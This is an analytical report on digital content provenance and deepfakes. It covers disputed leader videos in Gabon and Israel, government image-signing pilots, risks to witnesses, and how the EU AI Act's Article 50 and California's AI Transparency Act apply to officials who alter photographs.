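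The experiments show that people draw conclusions from missing labels and broken records. When a missing credential should matter can be calculated from the odds that a picture is genuine, which are the chance that it is genuine divided by the chance that it is fake. A viewer who starts out 80 per cent confident that it is genuine has odds of 4 to 1.

A viewer who finds no credential updates the odds that a picture is genuine by multiplying them by the share of genuine pictures without a credential, divided by the share of fakes without one. If fakes never have a credential, the second share is 1. If 1 per cent of genuine pictures then have one, 99 per cent do not, and the multiplier is 0.99. If 90 per cent have one, the multiplier is 0.1. All the figures in the table are assumed for illustration.

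| Genuine photographs that reach the viewer with a credential (assumed) | Multiplier when there is none | Chance that the picture is genuine, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 79.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 28.6% |
| 4.5%, because 90% start with one but platforms remove 95% of those | 0.955 | 79.3% |

At 1 per cent, a missing credential is almost worthless as evidence, and a viewer would be wrong to become suspicious because of it. At 90 per cent, the same absence would make a confident viewer doubtful. The last row shows why more signing cameras would not be enough to bring this about. Credentials must also survive until someone sees the picture, and in The Washington Post's 2025 test all eight platforms removed them.

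The right percentage also depends on the kind of picture. If a news agency signs nearly everything and publishes the signed files on its own site, it is reasonable to question a file there that has no credential. But a bystander's video of an arrest is not suspect just because the agency's photographers have better equipment. An official who encourages people to distrust that video because it lacks a credential is applying the 90 per cent row to a case that belongs in the first row.

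The table is based on the assumption that fakes never have a credential. If a few do, as Horshack's picture of a pug did, a missing credential is slightly weaker evidence that a picture is fake.

A missing AI label should instead make a viewer more confident that a picture is genuine, because platforms put these labels mainly on fakes. LeeYouk reports that Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in their sample. If this rate held generally and no genuine picture were labelled, 67 per cent of fakes would have no label, and a missing label would multiply the odds that a picture is genuine by about 1.5. The viewer who began 80 per cent confident that the picture was genuine should then be about 86 per cent confident.

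Some of the extra trust that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured in unlabelled pictures could therefore be reasonable, but not when the picture comes from a government that knows how to avoid the labels. If such a government's fakes are never labelled, the multiplier is 1, and a missing label should not change how much a viewer trusts the picture.

### Whether a credential can defeat a denial

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a credential stops an official's own supporters from believing the official's false denial. Trattner and colleagues tested credentials but did not include a denial. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno studied denials, but they used a fact-check instead of a credential, and it addressed a politician's claim about a written story.

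An official's supporters may judge a recording without thinking about the file itself. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a recording that an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted in March 2024. In it, Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly ordered soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators at Beam Reports found that AI had generated the recording. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters judged the recording mainly by its source and by whether it fitted their political views, and some who believed it excused what it seemed to show. People who comment on a political post are probably more partisan than the general public, but they resemble the supporters whom an official's denial is meant to reach.

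Some of the evidence is also encouraging. Denials of video mostly failed in the American studies even without a credential, and the fact-check result suggests that answering a denial directly can remove at least a small gain from it. A credential might do the same if a trusted news organisation explained it, but a small icon beside the video probably would not, because Feng and colleagues found that people often misunderstood provenance information.

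In a direct test, researchers could show supporters and opponents a genuine, embarrassing video of a politician who is still in office. They would vary whether the politician calls the video fake, whether it has a valid credential, and who signed the credential, since supporters may reject a newspaper's signature but accept one from the politician's own department. They should ask participants separately whether they think the video is genuine and whether they would still vote for the politician. In the German experiment, most of the advantage of lying did not depend on viewers thinking the video was fake, so a credential could persuade supporters that a video is real without changing how they vote.

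## Governments that sign their images and witnesses who cannot

The public took a genuine video of the president of Gabon for a fake in 2019, and the same happened to the prime minister of Israel in 2026. In both cases everybody knew which office had released the footage, but viewers doubted what it showed about the leader's health. Signed records might help a government in this position, but a signature from the same office would not have reassured people who thought the office was lying.

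### A president's New Year address

Ali Bongo left Gabon in October 2018 for medical treatment in Saudi Arabia and London. For months the public saw only a few official photographs and a silent video of him, and on 9 December the vice president announced that Bongo had had a stroke. His recorded New Year address was supposed to reassure people. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), critics noticed that he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him, said that Bongo's eyes moved out of time with his jaw and called the video a deepfake. Hany Farid thought something looked wrong and the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought the video was not a deepfake, but neither would give a definite answer.

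A week after Bongo's video address, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video. Later forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019). The article concluded that the mere idea of deepfakes had made a precarious situation worse. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

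The soldiers' statement suggests that deepfakes mattered less to them than to Moubamba. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes them condemning people who displayed "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". They seem to have accepted that the man on the screen was Bongo and objected that he was unfit to govern. Proof that a camera had recorded him would not have answered that complaint. The public needed reliable reporting on his health, but the government blocked almost all the news sites that criticised its secrecy.

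### Netanyahu's six fingers

The Israeli case produced far more evidence. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Benjamin Netanyahu visited bombed towns, a hospital and military bases. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) reports that journalists had little or no access to these visits and that his office distributed the videos. On 12 March he held his first press conference of the war, by video link. He seemed to have six fingers on his right hand in a blurred frame from the conference, and people on X concluded that Israel was using an AI double to conceal his death.

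In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) lists other events that had already fed the rumour, including Netanyahu's absence from a meeting on 11 March, a cancelled visit by American envoys and an apparently AI-generated video of him lying on rubble. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though that count presumably includes denials.

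Netanyahu's office answered with more videos, and doubters found new faults in them. The explanations below come from Tuquero's second article, *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (2026), Nilsson-Julien's *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (2026), and Chowdhury's *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (2026).

| Video | What doubters pointed to | Likely explanation |
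|---|---|---|
| 12 March, press conference by video link | A sixth finger | Light on the edge of his palm; clearer copies show five fingers |
| 15 March, a café near Jerusalem | Coffee that stayed level and stains that vanished | Video compression and a cut between shots |
| 15 March, the same café | A receipt dated 2024 and guards in face masks, as if during the pandemic | Clearer copies show 2026, and the bodyguards wear masks to hide their identities |
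| 16 March, greeting people outdoors | A ring that disappeared from his finger | Compression or dropped frames |

On 17 March he posted another video, in which the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said Trump had asked him to check that he was all right. Some viewers then compared his ears with those in older pictures of him.

AI tools made the confusion worse. Grok, X's built-in chatbot, told users that the six fingers were visible and that it could find no original video from a mainstream outlet. Some of its later answers called the café video a deepfake. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reported that one detector rated that video "96.9 percent AI-generated" while others reached the opposite result. On 16 March, Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article declaring the café video fake, with a screenshot of a detector's result. X's Community Notes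 had correctly identified the altered arrest picture in January but wrongly called the 16 March video fake because of the ring.

Specialists did better, but their results differed. WITNESS, the human rights organisation where Mahsa Alimardani works, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that sends disputed media to experts. Three of its teams examined the café video for flaws in lip movement, gaze, motion and pixels, and found no significant evidence of AI. They attributed an anomaly around the cup to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. GetReal Security, Farid's company, also found no signs of manipulation. Two researchers at Northwestern University could read the date on the café's terminal as 2026, but their tools gave mixed results, which anyone determined to doubt the video could have quoted without mentioning the date.

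The best evidence came from people outside the prime minister's office. Reuters matched the café's interior to older pictures of it and confirmed the date from photographs and videos the café posted that day. Netanyahu met foreign reporters in person in Jerusalem on 19 March, a date NDTV confirms. "I am alive — and you are all witnesses," he told them, according to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’*. Chris Van Hollen, an American senator and fierce critic of Netanyahu, had already said publicly that Netanyahu was not dead. CNN and other international outlets filmed the reporters questioning Netanyahu, but the rumours persisted, according to Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'* (2026).

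His office could have held such a meeting a week earlier, though it would have had to weigh the risk of Iranian missiles. A signature on the café video would have been a poor substitute. The office's own signature would only have confirmed that the office had published the video, which everyone knew. A signature made inside the camera would have been better evidence against an AI double, but not against the claim that the footage was old, because a video from the pandemic could still have received a C2PA timestamp in March 2026.

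A signed list of edits would have been more useful in the dispute over one of Trump's video addresses. In September 2025, viewers took glitches in the video for signs of a deepfake. According to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*, Farid attributed the glitches to morph cuts, which blend one take into the next. If the editing program had recorded those cuts, the White House could have pointed to them the same day.

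### The embassy in Guinea

At the end of April 2025, the US Embassy in Conakry, Guinea, started a pilot to let people check whether a picture really came from the embassy. Earlier that year, deepfakes had shown the French ambassador and Guinean politicians in compromising situations. Another viral video spread the false claim that US forces were training Guinean troops to attack civilians.

Staff at the US embassy in Guinea use a tool from the watermarking company Digimarc on photographs of American diplomats and officials before publishing them. The tool attaches Content Credentials and hides a watermark in the pixels. The pictures also have a visible embassy logo and the address of a checking site, as Digimarc's *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025) describes. To check a picture, a Guinean has to download it, open the site and upload the file. If the picture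 has valid credentials from somebody else, the site reports that they are valid but that the picture did not come from the embassy.

Most Guineans who follow the U.S. Embassy do so on Facebook, which strips the credentials from its pictures. The embassy had considered C2PA unsuitable until it could add a watermark that leads back to the stored record. The watermark solves the problem of removal, but checking a picture is still slow. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, Dom Guinard of Digimarc says the company has an app that scans pictures with a phone's camera. But Guineans mostly see the pictures on their phones, and a phone cannot scan its own screen. Guinard concedes that the process is "not the best user experience" and wants browsers and social networks to do the checking themselves.

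The only result Guinard gives is that the tool received positive comments on the embassy's social media. Neither his account nor Digimarc's gives the number of people who checked a picture or an example of a fake that somebody caught. Digimarc wrote in May 2025 that nobody had detected any manipulated embassy images, but Guinard says in the interview that the embassy had had "a few incidents where content was counterfeited". Those incidents may have happened later or involved something other than images.

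The system also could not have refuted the deepfakes that prompted the pilot. They would have had no embassy record, but that would not have proved them fake, because staff mainly signed pictures of officials, and an ordinary embassy photograph of a building or an event would have had no record either. The site is good at confirming a signed picture but much weaker at exposing a false one. An altered copy of a signed picture may even keep its watermark, so a user has to compare the copy with the stored record. The embassy's name alone would wrongly suggest that the copy is authentic. A forger could also copy the logo and print the address of a fake checking site beside it.

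### The trial in Britain

On 6 October 2026 the British government announced its own trial of Content Credentials. Government Communications, part of the Cabinet Office, said it would test them on some of its digital content "over the next few weeks". The labels are supposed to show who created the content, where, with which tools, and how it was edited. Anyone can check a file with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect, which accepted an AI picture signed by a faulty Nikon camera.

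The announcement does not list the kinds of content in the trial or mention a watermark. Without one, anyone who saves a government picture from a platform that strips credentials will find no record and have to look for the original on an official site. The government does not appear to have published results by early December.

The government had reasons to prefer signing its own pictures to searching for fakes. In May, a member of Parliament asked what it was doing to authenticate official media cryptographically. The minister replied the next month, citing AI-driven tools, verification systems and services that keep official content out of unsuitable settings (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Disinformation*). In December, ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians and said there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes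 of Politicians*). If they are right, a government has a better chance of proving which pictures are its own than of identifying forgeries.

A checker can display recorded edits, but only a person who knows what happened can judge whether an edit is misleading. The announcement's claim that people can check that content "has not been changed in a misleading way" therefore overstates what the technology can do.

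### Valid signatures on false pictures

Signing works well against impersonators. If someone posts an invented emergency order under the logo of a ministry that reliably signs its orders, a reporter can quickly find that the signature is missing. Signing does not protect the public from false images that the ministry itself publishes. If the White House had signed its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping, the signature would have been valid, and a checking site like the embassy's would have correctly identified the White House as the source. People who took that result as confirmation that she had wept would have been worse off than if they had not checked.

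An Iranian example is more awkward because the event was real. After the strike on the school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's backpack smeared with blood and dust. Chopra reports that the news agency AFP found it was very likely AI-generated. Few people online seemed to mind, and one wrote that the picture was probably edited "but the meaning is real". If the government had signed this picture, it would have carried the same mark as an honest photograph of the graves.

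Governments can also release fakes without signing them. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that Citizen Lab researchers had previously found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Such a campaign would be unlikely to sign its videos as Israeli. If the public learned to associate signing with honesty, Israel could benefit from its signed videos while the unsigned ones circulated separately.

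An agency that has signed an altered photograph cannot easily claim later that an impostor made it, and if the file lists the edits, critics can start by examining them. But the agency decides how much of the edit history to include, so a rule requiring staff to sign the original and every later version would serve the public better than a signature on only the finished picture.

### Election observers in Venezuela

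Independent observers need people to believe their pictures in places where the authorities may accuse the observers of lying. In 2024 the Carter Center, which monitors elections, tested signed photographs during its mission in Venezuela. Ingo Boltz, who worked on the mission, describes the trial in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*.

The Center rejected dedicated cameras as too expensive and installed two apps on its staff's work phones, a commercial product and a free, open-source app from the human rights sector. The Center trained the observers to use both, but many still opened the phone's ordinary camera when something happened quickly, because the moment can pass while an app takes several seconds to start. Some apps also needed an internet connection or limited the length of videos.

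Keeping the credentials intact was also difficult. Sending a picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal removed them, and so did saving it to an iPhone's camera roll. Email attachments and most cloud storage preserved them. The public checking sites the team tried gave varying results. Microsoft's and Adobe's sites warned that the open-source app's credentials were of "unknown" origin because its certificate was not on their lists. An honest observer using that app could therefore look less trustworthy than one using the commercial app. The official trust list and conformance programme have changed since then, so the results might differ now.

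Neither app could sign pictures with the Carter Center's certificate. The signature named the app's maker, so it was evidence that the app had taken the picture, but not that a Carter Center observer had been holding the phone. The Center could have added its own signature later with a separate tool, but Boltz did not think this would help, because people who distrust the Center would also distrust its signature and those who trust it do not need one.

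That argument also applies to governments that sign finished pictures, except when someone trusts the embassy in Conakry but is unsure that a picture came from it. Boltz accepts that a later signature can show who last handled a file, but he argues that this does little to persuade an opponent, who suspects the Center itself rather than an impostor.

Boltz preferred signing at the moment of capture. Some apps use the phone's security hardware to make locations harder to fake. Some send details of the device and picture to an outside service, such as a blockchain, that permanently records when the picture was created. These measures suited observers who worked openly for a known organisation, but prosecutors could use a permanent record of the device as evidence against a Venezuelan who filmed a soldier.

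### People who film the state

In 2019, long before the war in Iran, Sam Gregory told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil feared a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation. Gregory, who now runs WITNESS, said in 2026 that realistic AI gives officials "an instant alibi", because they can raise doubt about a real recording without offering evidence. Human rights groups have responded by having experts validate footage before anyone challenges it.

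A signature made at capture would help these witnesses more than it helps most governments, because witnesses have no press office and often no other footage to compare with theirs. But they are less likely to be able to sign their pictures, because few phones do it. Free apps exist, but a bystander would need to install one before the violence started, remember to open it and avoid sharing the picture through the usual messaging services. The Carter Center's observers struggled with this even after training.

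The provenance record might endanger a bystander who manages to sign a picture, because it can include the exact location, the time and details about the person who took it. Boltz warns of "persecution through metadata", in which an authoritarian government uses the records to identify large numbers of activists. After Masud Piyahu filmed the lone protester in Tehran, a record of his phone would have given Iranian prosecutors another way to find him.

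The standard gives witnesses some protection. They do not have to give their names, because proof of identity is a separate, optional statement, and programs can redact locations. But the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that some kinds of statement cannot be redacted, and that companies could build products that override the standard's privacy guidance. In its own study of possible harms, which the paper draws on, C2PA acknowledges that redacted information "may still be accessible", that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations", and that state actors might abuse the system.

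The Forum's report is mainly a technical review, but it urges people to understand how the system affects privacy and identity while adoption is still early. Gregory, of WITNESS, makes more specific requests. He supports provenance standards and also wants detection tools that work on compressed video, in every part of the world and on every method of generation. In 2019 he asked large technology companies to build both provenance and detection checks into their platforms, and argued that researchers, journalists and platforms should do most of the work rather than leave it to the audience. He thinks witnesses should protect the integrity of what they film, but that this will not be enough alone.

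### What the standard's supporters can answer

Supporters can reply that nobody has to take part. C2PA (2025) describes its goal as "global, opt-in, adoption" that meets privacy requirements and takes account of human rights. A witness who leaves the feature off still has the video and can support it with other recordings, landmarks and testimony. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, presents credentials as a way to help audiences decide what to trust, so a viewer could still trust an unsigned video.

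This reply is strong as long as people can really choose. Boltz expects signing to spread once it is built into phone cameras, and anyone who wants to stay anonymous would then have to find the right settings and use them correctly. A government could also require signing for anyone submitting evidence or publishing news. Even without such a rule, viewers may wrongly suspect a bystander's unsigned video once signed ones become common.

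Engineers can reduce the conflict between proof and anonymity, as Apple did by using one shared signature for all Reference Images. A C2PA camera could leave out the location and the owner's name unless the owner adds them. Neither design would protect a witness if the camera angle reveals which balcony they were standing on.

A newsroom could also receive the witness's original file through a secure channel, check where and when it was filmed, remove the identifying details and publish the video under its own signature. C2PA allows this. Viewers would have to trust the newsroom, and a hostile government would reject its signature as it might reject the Carter Center's. But the newsroom would still hold the original, which it could show to an independent expert or a court without publishing the witness's name.

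Police forces and ministries have much less reason to stay anonymous than witnesses do. Their cameras could record the agency, time and place by default, and officials could ask to withhold a detail when disclosing it would endanger someone. Phone makers should leave identity and location out by default and let users choose to include them.

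## What the law requires of officials, AI companies and platforms

The US embassy in Guinea and the British government signed their pictures voluntarily, but since 2 August 2026 two laws have required some kinds of marking. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI tools and to those who use the tools to make deepfakes, including public authorities. The California AI Transparency Act applies to companies that make AI tools and will later cover platforms and camera and phone makers. An official who posts an altered photograph without a label can therefore break the European law but not the Californian one.

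### Marks for software and labels for people

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity.

Providers must mark synthetic images, video, sound and text so that software can detect them as AI-made or AI-altered, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let providers use watermarks, signed metadata or another technique, provided it is reliable and works with other companies' systems as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also give people a way to check for the mark. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court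 of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Under the guidelines, ordinary edits such as minor cropping, colour correction, blurring faces and obscuring backgrounds need no mark, so Ro Khanna's Thanksgiving photograph would probably not have needed one. "Substantial facial modification" and changes to the colour of a person's skin do need a mark, but it only has to show that AI was involved. Providers need not keep a full history of the file, so a tool can comply without keeping a copy of the original face.

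A deployer that makes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and that someone could mistake for genuine or true. This applies whether or not the deployer intended to deceive anyone. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools by the time they first see the content, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

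The duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August, but companies whose AI tools were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August, which alone would exempt the altered arrest photograph from January. Trump's altered picture with Xi Jinping appeared seven weeks after the duty began.

A voluntary code of practice offers a recognised way to comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the code on 10 June and later judged it adequate. Providers and deployers that sign can rely on its measures as evidence of compliance. Those that don't sign have the same duties but must prove compliance in another way, and regulators may ask them for more information.

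### How an official in the EU could avoid the label

A ministry that uses AI to change a suspect's face is a deployer and must label the result. It could try to rely on the exception for uses of AI that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The guidelines give the example of an undercover AI agent, which could not do its job if it had to disclose that it was AI. They require the authorising law to specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and to protect other people's rights. If the police also use the system for another purpose, the normal rules apply to that use.

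Police do not investigate a crime by publishing an arrest photograph. A force might argue that publicity deters crime. The exception can cover messages to the public, since another of the guidelines' examples is an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat. But the force would still need a law that allowed this kind of use, and it is hard to see how a law with proper safeguards could allow officers to fake a suspect's tears.

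Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry might claim this exclusion for an altered picture of an air strike. Critics could answer that a picture published to win over voters also serves a political purpose, so the use was not exclusively military.

Officials can probably avoid the label most easily by reposting other people's images. Under the guidelines, a private person is not a deployer if they make a deepfake at home and post it on social media. Nor is anyone who only distributes content others made. If a supporter made a picture of a weeping suspect and a minister reposted it, Article 50 would not require either of them to label it. The minister's office would be responsible if it had directed the supporter's use of AI, but a regulator would have to prove that. A regulator would face the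 same difficulty with the Xi picture, because nobody has established who altered it before Trump posted it.

Article 50 also does not cover alterations made without AI, such as the Park Service's crops. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deceptive images, whatever tool made them, among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks. That gives platforms a reason to act but does not require officials to disclose anything.

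National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. Article 99(8) of the Act lets each country decide how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a national regulator might be unable to fine its own government for breaking the rule.

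### California's duties on companies

California passed SB 942 in 2024. AB 853 delayed that law's start until 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. SB 1000 took effect on 30 September 2026 and changed the rules for AI companies, so some guides from August are out of date.

| Who must comply | Starting date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generative AI systems that the public can use in California | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, and offer a free tool to read it |
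| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Detect provenance data that follow a recognised standard, and let users inspect them |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosure |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | 1 January 2028 | Build provenance records into new devices |

The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) requires the hidden disclosure to name the company, the AI system and its version, give the date and time, and state whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must also be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. In January, SynthID did not show which program somebody had used to add the tears. Such a disclosure could have identified the program, but it would not have included the original face.

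SB 1000 extended these duties to small companies by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. It also dropped a rule that companies must offer users a visible label. The legislature reasoned that people lose trust when visible and hidden information conflict. As a result, viewers will see no provenance information unless they use a checking tool or a platform displays the record.

California and the EU also define minor edits differently. California exempts changes to brightness, contrast and colour, so an AI tool that only darkened a suspect's skin would apparently not have to disclose it. The EU guidelines require a mark for that change. Khanna's edit would need a disclosure in California, because obscuring part of a picture is not on the state's list of minor changes.

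The platform rules could matter more to the public than the rules for AI companies. From January, a large platform must tell users when reliable provenance data show that AI made or substantially altered a file, or that a camera captured it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Users must be able to inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link. AB 853, as passed in 2025, also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping these data where keeping them is feasible. All eight platforms that The Washington Post tested removed such data. The definition of a platform also covers services that let someone message more than 100 people at once, which seems to include the apps that stripped credentials from the Carter Center's pictures.

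Only state authorities can enforce the Act. Private individuals cannot sue under it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Someone whose face an official had altered in a picture would have to persuade the authorities to act, and the authorities could act only against a company that had failed to mark the picture.

The federal government may try to weaken these rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) predicted that the order would affect California most because it had passed more AI rules than any other state. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need help from the courts or Congress. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years,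 according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It is debatable whether a duty to mark a model's output counts as targeting its development.

A lawsuit over another California law may indicate how judges will treat the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a requirement that AI companies disclose what data they train on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block that law and that California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision. Even if California wins, a company could argue that marking every picture is a heavier burden than publishing a description of its data.

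### Older rules that bind federal officials

California could not extend its Act to the White House, because the US Constitution prevents states from directly regulating the federal government. Several federal rules affect what officials publish, but they were written to address other problems.

The closest rule is a long-standing Justice Department regulation on publicity about criminal cases. Under it, the department's staff are not to release information to influence a trial, and are not to provide photographs of a defendant unless doing so serves a law enforcement purpose. The regulation does not cover White House communications staff or the Department of Homeland Security, which between them posted both pictures of Nekima Levy Armstrong. To protect the verdict, a judge can question potential jurors about such a picture or move the trial, but neither step takes the post down.

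Records laws require officials to preserve documents but do not require the documents to be accurate. These laws could still help expose an alteration if the original file and the edited versions survive. People can request a department's records under freedom of information law, as The Guardian did after the inauguration dispute. To request White House records, they generally have to wait until five years after the president leaves office, under the Presidential Records Act.

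Government guidelines also cover the quality of the information that agencies publish, but they exempt press releases. An agency could argue that a social media post announcing an arrest counts as a press release.

Immunity makes it difficult to sue federal officials for defamation. In *Barr v. Matteo*, a 1959 case about a press release, the Supreme Court protected a federal official from a libel suit over a statement made as part of his job. Under a later statute, the government normally replaces the official as the defendant if the official was acting within the scope of employment. But the government has not agreed to be sued for libel or slander, so courts usually dismiss the case. To avoid that, the victim would have to show that posting the picture was outside the official's job, which is hard to argue about a communications officer.

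A constitutional claim is not much easier. In *Paul v. Davis*, decided in 1976, police had given shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a photograph of Edward Davis, whose charge was still pending and was later dismissed. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process. Levy Armstrong's case differs because somebody falsified her picture, but a court could still treat her injury as damage to her reputation.

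### Satire and free speech

Critics of labelling rules argue that a compulsory label can ruin a joke and that officials might enforce the rules mainly against their opponents. American courts take the first concern seriously. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a different Californian law, on deceptive election media, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The judge found that the required label would fill the screen.

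California's current Act largely avoids that problem because its disclosure is hidden, so a satirist's video looks the same with or without it. The EU requires disclosure even for satire, but allows a lighter form that doesn't spoil the work. To qualify, the work must be "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional to the people who see it. If it also informs the public, the normal labelling rule applies.

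The White House's meme defence would probably fail this test because the caption announced a real arrest, which made the post at least partly informative. Zach Henry's argument also weakens the defence, since he expected older relatives to mistake such pictures for real ones. Under the guidelines, deployers should consider whether elderly people in the likely audience could be misled, and that possibility alone may be enough to make the picture a deepfake.

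Free speech is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only government accounts. The First Amendment protects people from the government and does not give a press office the right to disobey Congress. But a president or member of Congress also speaks as a politician, so a labelling rule would be safer if it applied to official posts and not campaign accounts. Limiting the rule to official posts would also reduce the risk of selective enforcement, since no private critic would have to comply. But the president's own appointees might be responsible for enforcing it, and they would have little incentive to do so.

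### One altered arrest photograph under both laws

Suppose that after 2 December 2026 a staff member at a government press office uses an AI tool to alter a genuine photograph of a calm woman under arrest so that she appears to be weeping. The office then posts the picture without a label.

If the office belongs to an interior ministry in the EU, Article 50 requires the tool's provider to mark the file and the ministry to add a visible label. The woman could complain to the national regulator, and according to the guidelines, data protection law and rights over a person's image also apply. An EU directive on the presumption of innocence requires governments to prevent officials from publicly presenting suspects as guilty. Even the unaltered photograph could therefore be unlawful if it showed her in handcuffs beside a caption declaring her guilt.

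Even if the office belongs to a US federal department, the Californian Act requires the tool's maker to include a hidden disclosure in the image, as long as the public in California can use the tool. The department itself has no duty under the Act. From January, a large platform would have to let users see the disclosure if the platform could read it and it was still in the file, which it might not be if someone had posted a screenshot.

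Small changes to the story change what each law requires:

| What the press office does | Article 50 in the EU | California's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the tears with AI | The tool must mark the picture and the office must label it | The tool must include a hidden disclosure |
| Paints the tears by hand, without AI | No duty | No duty on the office or the software maker |
| Reposts a weeping picture that a supporter made at home with AI | The tool must mark it, but nobody has to label it | The tool must include a hidden disclosure |
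| Only darkens her skin with AI | The tool must mark it, and the office must label it if it could mislead viewers | Apparently no disclosure |
| Posts the genuine picture with a false caption | No duty | No duty |

The American post might also break European law. The guidelines cover foreign deployers who expect people in the EU to see their deepfakes, including those who post them "on the globally accessible internet". The Act exempts foreign public authorities only when they use AI under certain agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, which implies that it covers their other uses. Read literally, Article 50 would therefore apply to an altered photograph that the White House posted on X today. But a European regulator has no realistic way to collect a fine from the White House. It would have a better chance of collecting one from the company that supplied the AI tool, but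 only if the company had failed to mark the picture.

Even with full compliance, viewers would not know from a label reading "altered with AI" whether the tool had changed the woman's face or removed a passer-by. Neither law requires the office to publish the original. A requirement to do so would have served Levy Armstrong better than any label, because the original showed exactly what had changed.

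### False claims that a real video is fake

Neither Article 50 nor the Californian Act covers an official who falsely calls a genuine video AI-made. Both laws regulate how files are marked, and the official has not produced a file. Trump's remark about the White House window would not have broken either law, even though his staff contradicted it.

The detection tools that both laws require offer little help to the person who filmed the video, because a missing mark does not prove that a video is real. California's rule on cameras and phones is more useful, because a signed record from a device is evidence that it recorded the scene. But the rule doesn't start until 2028 and covers only new devices, and Nikon's experience shows how a camera can sign a false picture.

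A law against false denials would be dangerous if it applied to everyone, because a government could use it to prosecute people who doubted official footage. Iran's judiciary already issues formal statements about which videos are fake. A rule could instead apply only to officials speaking about their own agencies. An official who called a video fake would have to identify the video and preserve any recording the agency held of the same event. After the window video, for example, the White House would have had to keep any security footage of that side of the building, and a court or congressional committee could have asked to see it.
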